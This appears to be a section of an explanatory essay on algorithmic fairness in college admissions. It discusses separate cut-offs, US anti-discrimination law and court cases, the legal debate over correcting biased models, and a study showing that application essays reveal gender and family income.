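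The outcomes on the list are only forecasts and may rest on biased records. Rambachan and colleagues argue that this is no reason to discard the model. They give the example of an employer that trains a model on performance reviews and suspects that the reviews undervalue one group. The reviews still contain some information about who is good at the job, so the employer can keep the predictions and lower that group's cut-off.

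A lower cut-off for group B corrects for biased grades if the bias is about the same for everyone in the group. If instructors mark down all of group B by the same amount, the order within the group is still right. If they mark down only the students with an accent, the order is wrong, and the university will admit the wrong people from B at any cut-off. The university also has to know roughly how large the bias is, which it cannot learn from the biased grades.

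A stated aim can also hide discrimination. Alvero and colleagues recount that elite American colleges began asking for essays and extracurricular records in the early twentieth century, when Jewish applicants were doing well on the admissions tests. The official purpose was to assess the whole person, but historians have concluded that the colleges wanted to keep admitting the Protestant students they had traditionally served.

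Rambachan and colleagues model the same problem among employers. When a regulator lets employers consider more characteristics, honest employers can predict performance better, but those who want to discriminate can more easily find a characteristic that reveals group membership and little else. The disclosure rules they recommend end this discrimination in the model, because the regulator can then see which characteristics predict performance. The result assumes that people with the same record perform equally well in both groups. It would also be less useful against a college that said it valued character for its own sake, because no later outcome could disprove the claim.

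### Separate cut-offs in American law

Even before 2023, an American university could not have applied most of these policies to race. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions system, which gave under-represented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. Lowering the cut-off by 20 points for those applicants would have admitted the same people. Ho and Xiang (2020) point out in *Affirmative Algorithms* that enforcing equal opportunity with separate cut-offs is a points system of this kind. On the same day as *Gratz*, the Court allowed Michigan's law school to consider race in individual reviews with no fixed points, but the 2023 ruling disallowed this too.

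A race-aware model, like the one that did best in the 2018 simulation of college admissions, would probably be hard to defend in court by showing that it was more accurate. Ho and Xiang cite a case in which the Supreme Court rejected a higher drinking age for men, although police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and only 0.18% of young women. The Court also refused to let a pension plan charge women more because they live longer on average. Those cases were about sex, and courts treat distinctions by race more strictly.

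The law thus rules out the policies that do best in the simulated college, along with most of the constrained policies, because they set separate cut-offs by race. Of the simulated policies, the lottery is the one an American university could most clearly adopt.

Universities have more freedom to consider family income or type of school, since courts usually apply their most lenient test to these categories. But Ho and Xiang warn that a court may treat a proxy as race if the university chose it for its racial effect, and the Justice Department takes that view of the disadvantage scale at Davis.

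### Whether correcting a model is discrimination

A university might instead correct the model and then apply one cut-off to everyone. Legal scholars disagree about whether that counts as treating people differently by race.

Ho and Xiang thought courts would regard most bias corrections as affirmative action. They doubted that a university could defend a correction by arguing that race was only one of many inputs, since that was also true at Michigan, or that the model used race in training but not when scoring applicants. They preferred a justification from government contracting cases, in which the Court had allowed numerical preferences that remedied an institution's own past discrimination. If a university could show that its preference for alumni children had put minority applicants at a disadvantage equivalent to 20 points, it could argue for adding 20 points to their scores. Ho and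 Xiang wrote this before the 2023 ruling and warned that the doctrine was unstable.

Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, objects that this concedes too much. A model's designer makes many choices, such as which data to collect and what outcome to predict, and several models can be equally accurate yet rank individuals differently. None of them is the true model, so applicants who would have done better under another version haven't lost anything they were entitled to. In Kim's view, replacing a biased label or filling gaps in the data removes an unfair obstacle rather than giving anyone a preference. Kim accepts that some corrections are probably unlawful, and that using race when scoring applicants is a gray area.

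Lee and colleagues' finding that rankings are unstable supports the factual part of this argument, but it may not settle the legal question. If a university compares ten equally accurate models and picks the one that admits the most Black students, it has still chosen that model because of race. Kim's argument is stronger for a university that changes the label because the old one was wrong, and would have changed it whichever group gained.

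The courts have been moving away from Kim's position. Banks, Charles and colleagues, in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, start from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates did better than Black ones. In April 2026 the Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais*, and five weeks later it referred to "our colorblind Constitution", the first time a majority had approved the phrase. Banks and colleagues argue that, under this reasoning, an employer that retrained its screening model to narrow a racial gap could be guilty of discrimination. Leaving the gap alone might be safer, since the model's designers had not considered race.

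Ho and Xiang are describing where the reasoning could lead, and they think following it there would be a mistake. *Ricci* can also be read more narrowly. The firefighters had studied for months for an exam whose results the city then threw away, whereas applicants have no such stake in an unreleased model. Ho and Xiang add that the Court did not object to the exam's designers seeking out minority firefighters' views while writing it. A university is therefore probably in a stronger legal position if it fixes a problem before it scores any real applicants.

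The federal government takes the stricter view. On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination", which covered software for student admissions, lending and hiring. The department argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial disparities while exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity. It wrote in its filing that developers would have to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion" and other characteristics, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). One official said that such laws force models "to produce false results", which assumes that a correct result exists, an assumption Kim rejects.

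Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, with new rules due on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The suit is therefore unlikely to settle the question. In July, the administration still cited the repealed law in a proposal directed at state AI rules (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

### Why a model without race is not blind

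Of the possible corrections, deleting race from a model's inputs carries the least legal risk. It can change a ranking a great deal, as it did at the engineering university that Lee and colleagues studied, but the model still responds to race through the many other parts of an application that are related to it. Kim reports that this is one of the few points about fairness on which researchers agree. Deleting all the related items as well might leave too little information to make predictions.

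Alvero and colleagues analysed 283,676 application essays by 93,136 people who applied to a selective public university system in 2015 and 2016. They trained three kinds of model to predict from the text of a single essay whether the writer was male or female and whether the family's income was above or below the median of about $43,000.

| | Guessing by the most common answer | Best model |
|---|---|---|
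| Gender | 58% | 80% |
| Family income | 50% | 69% |

All the applicants identified as Latinx, so the study could not test whether essays reveal race. For the same reason, the models were not simply picking up differences between racial groups. Applicants reported their own incomes, and the researchers left out anyone who reported less than $10,000.

A logistic regression that counted words did almost as well as a neural network. In one model's data, writers from poorer families used "undocumented" 6.5 times as often as those from richer families, who were more likely to mention scouting or Switzerland. Women used "softball" about 41 times as often as men. Each applicant submitted two or four essays, so a model that used all of them would probably be more accurate, as would the language models that universities now use to score essays.

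An applicant's group can sometimes be inferred from an essay, but this doesn't prove that a model scoring the essay uses that information. The model could ignore mentions of softball, and the university may want it to give credit for working to pay the rent. The risk is greatest when the model is trained on past human scores. If the readers favored stories about foreign travel, the model can learn to favor them too, even without any information about income. Alvero and colleagues suggest using the same methods to warn human readers about such patterns, but acknowledge that a college could also use them to identify a group and discriminate against it.

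Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a model trained to balance performance against fairness applied different cut-offs to different groups, although it had no data on who belonged to which. Banks and colleagues think a court would probably not treat a model's reliance on proxies for race as a racial classification, because the Supreme Court defines that term so formally. The university's decision to include fairness in the model's training would be easier to challenge, since the people who made that decision had race in mind.
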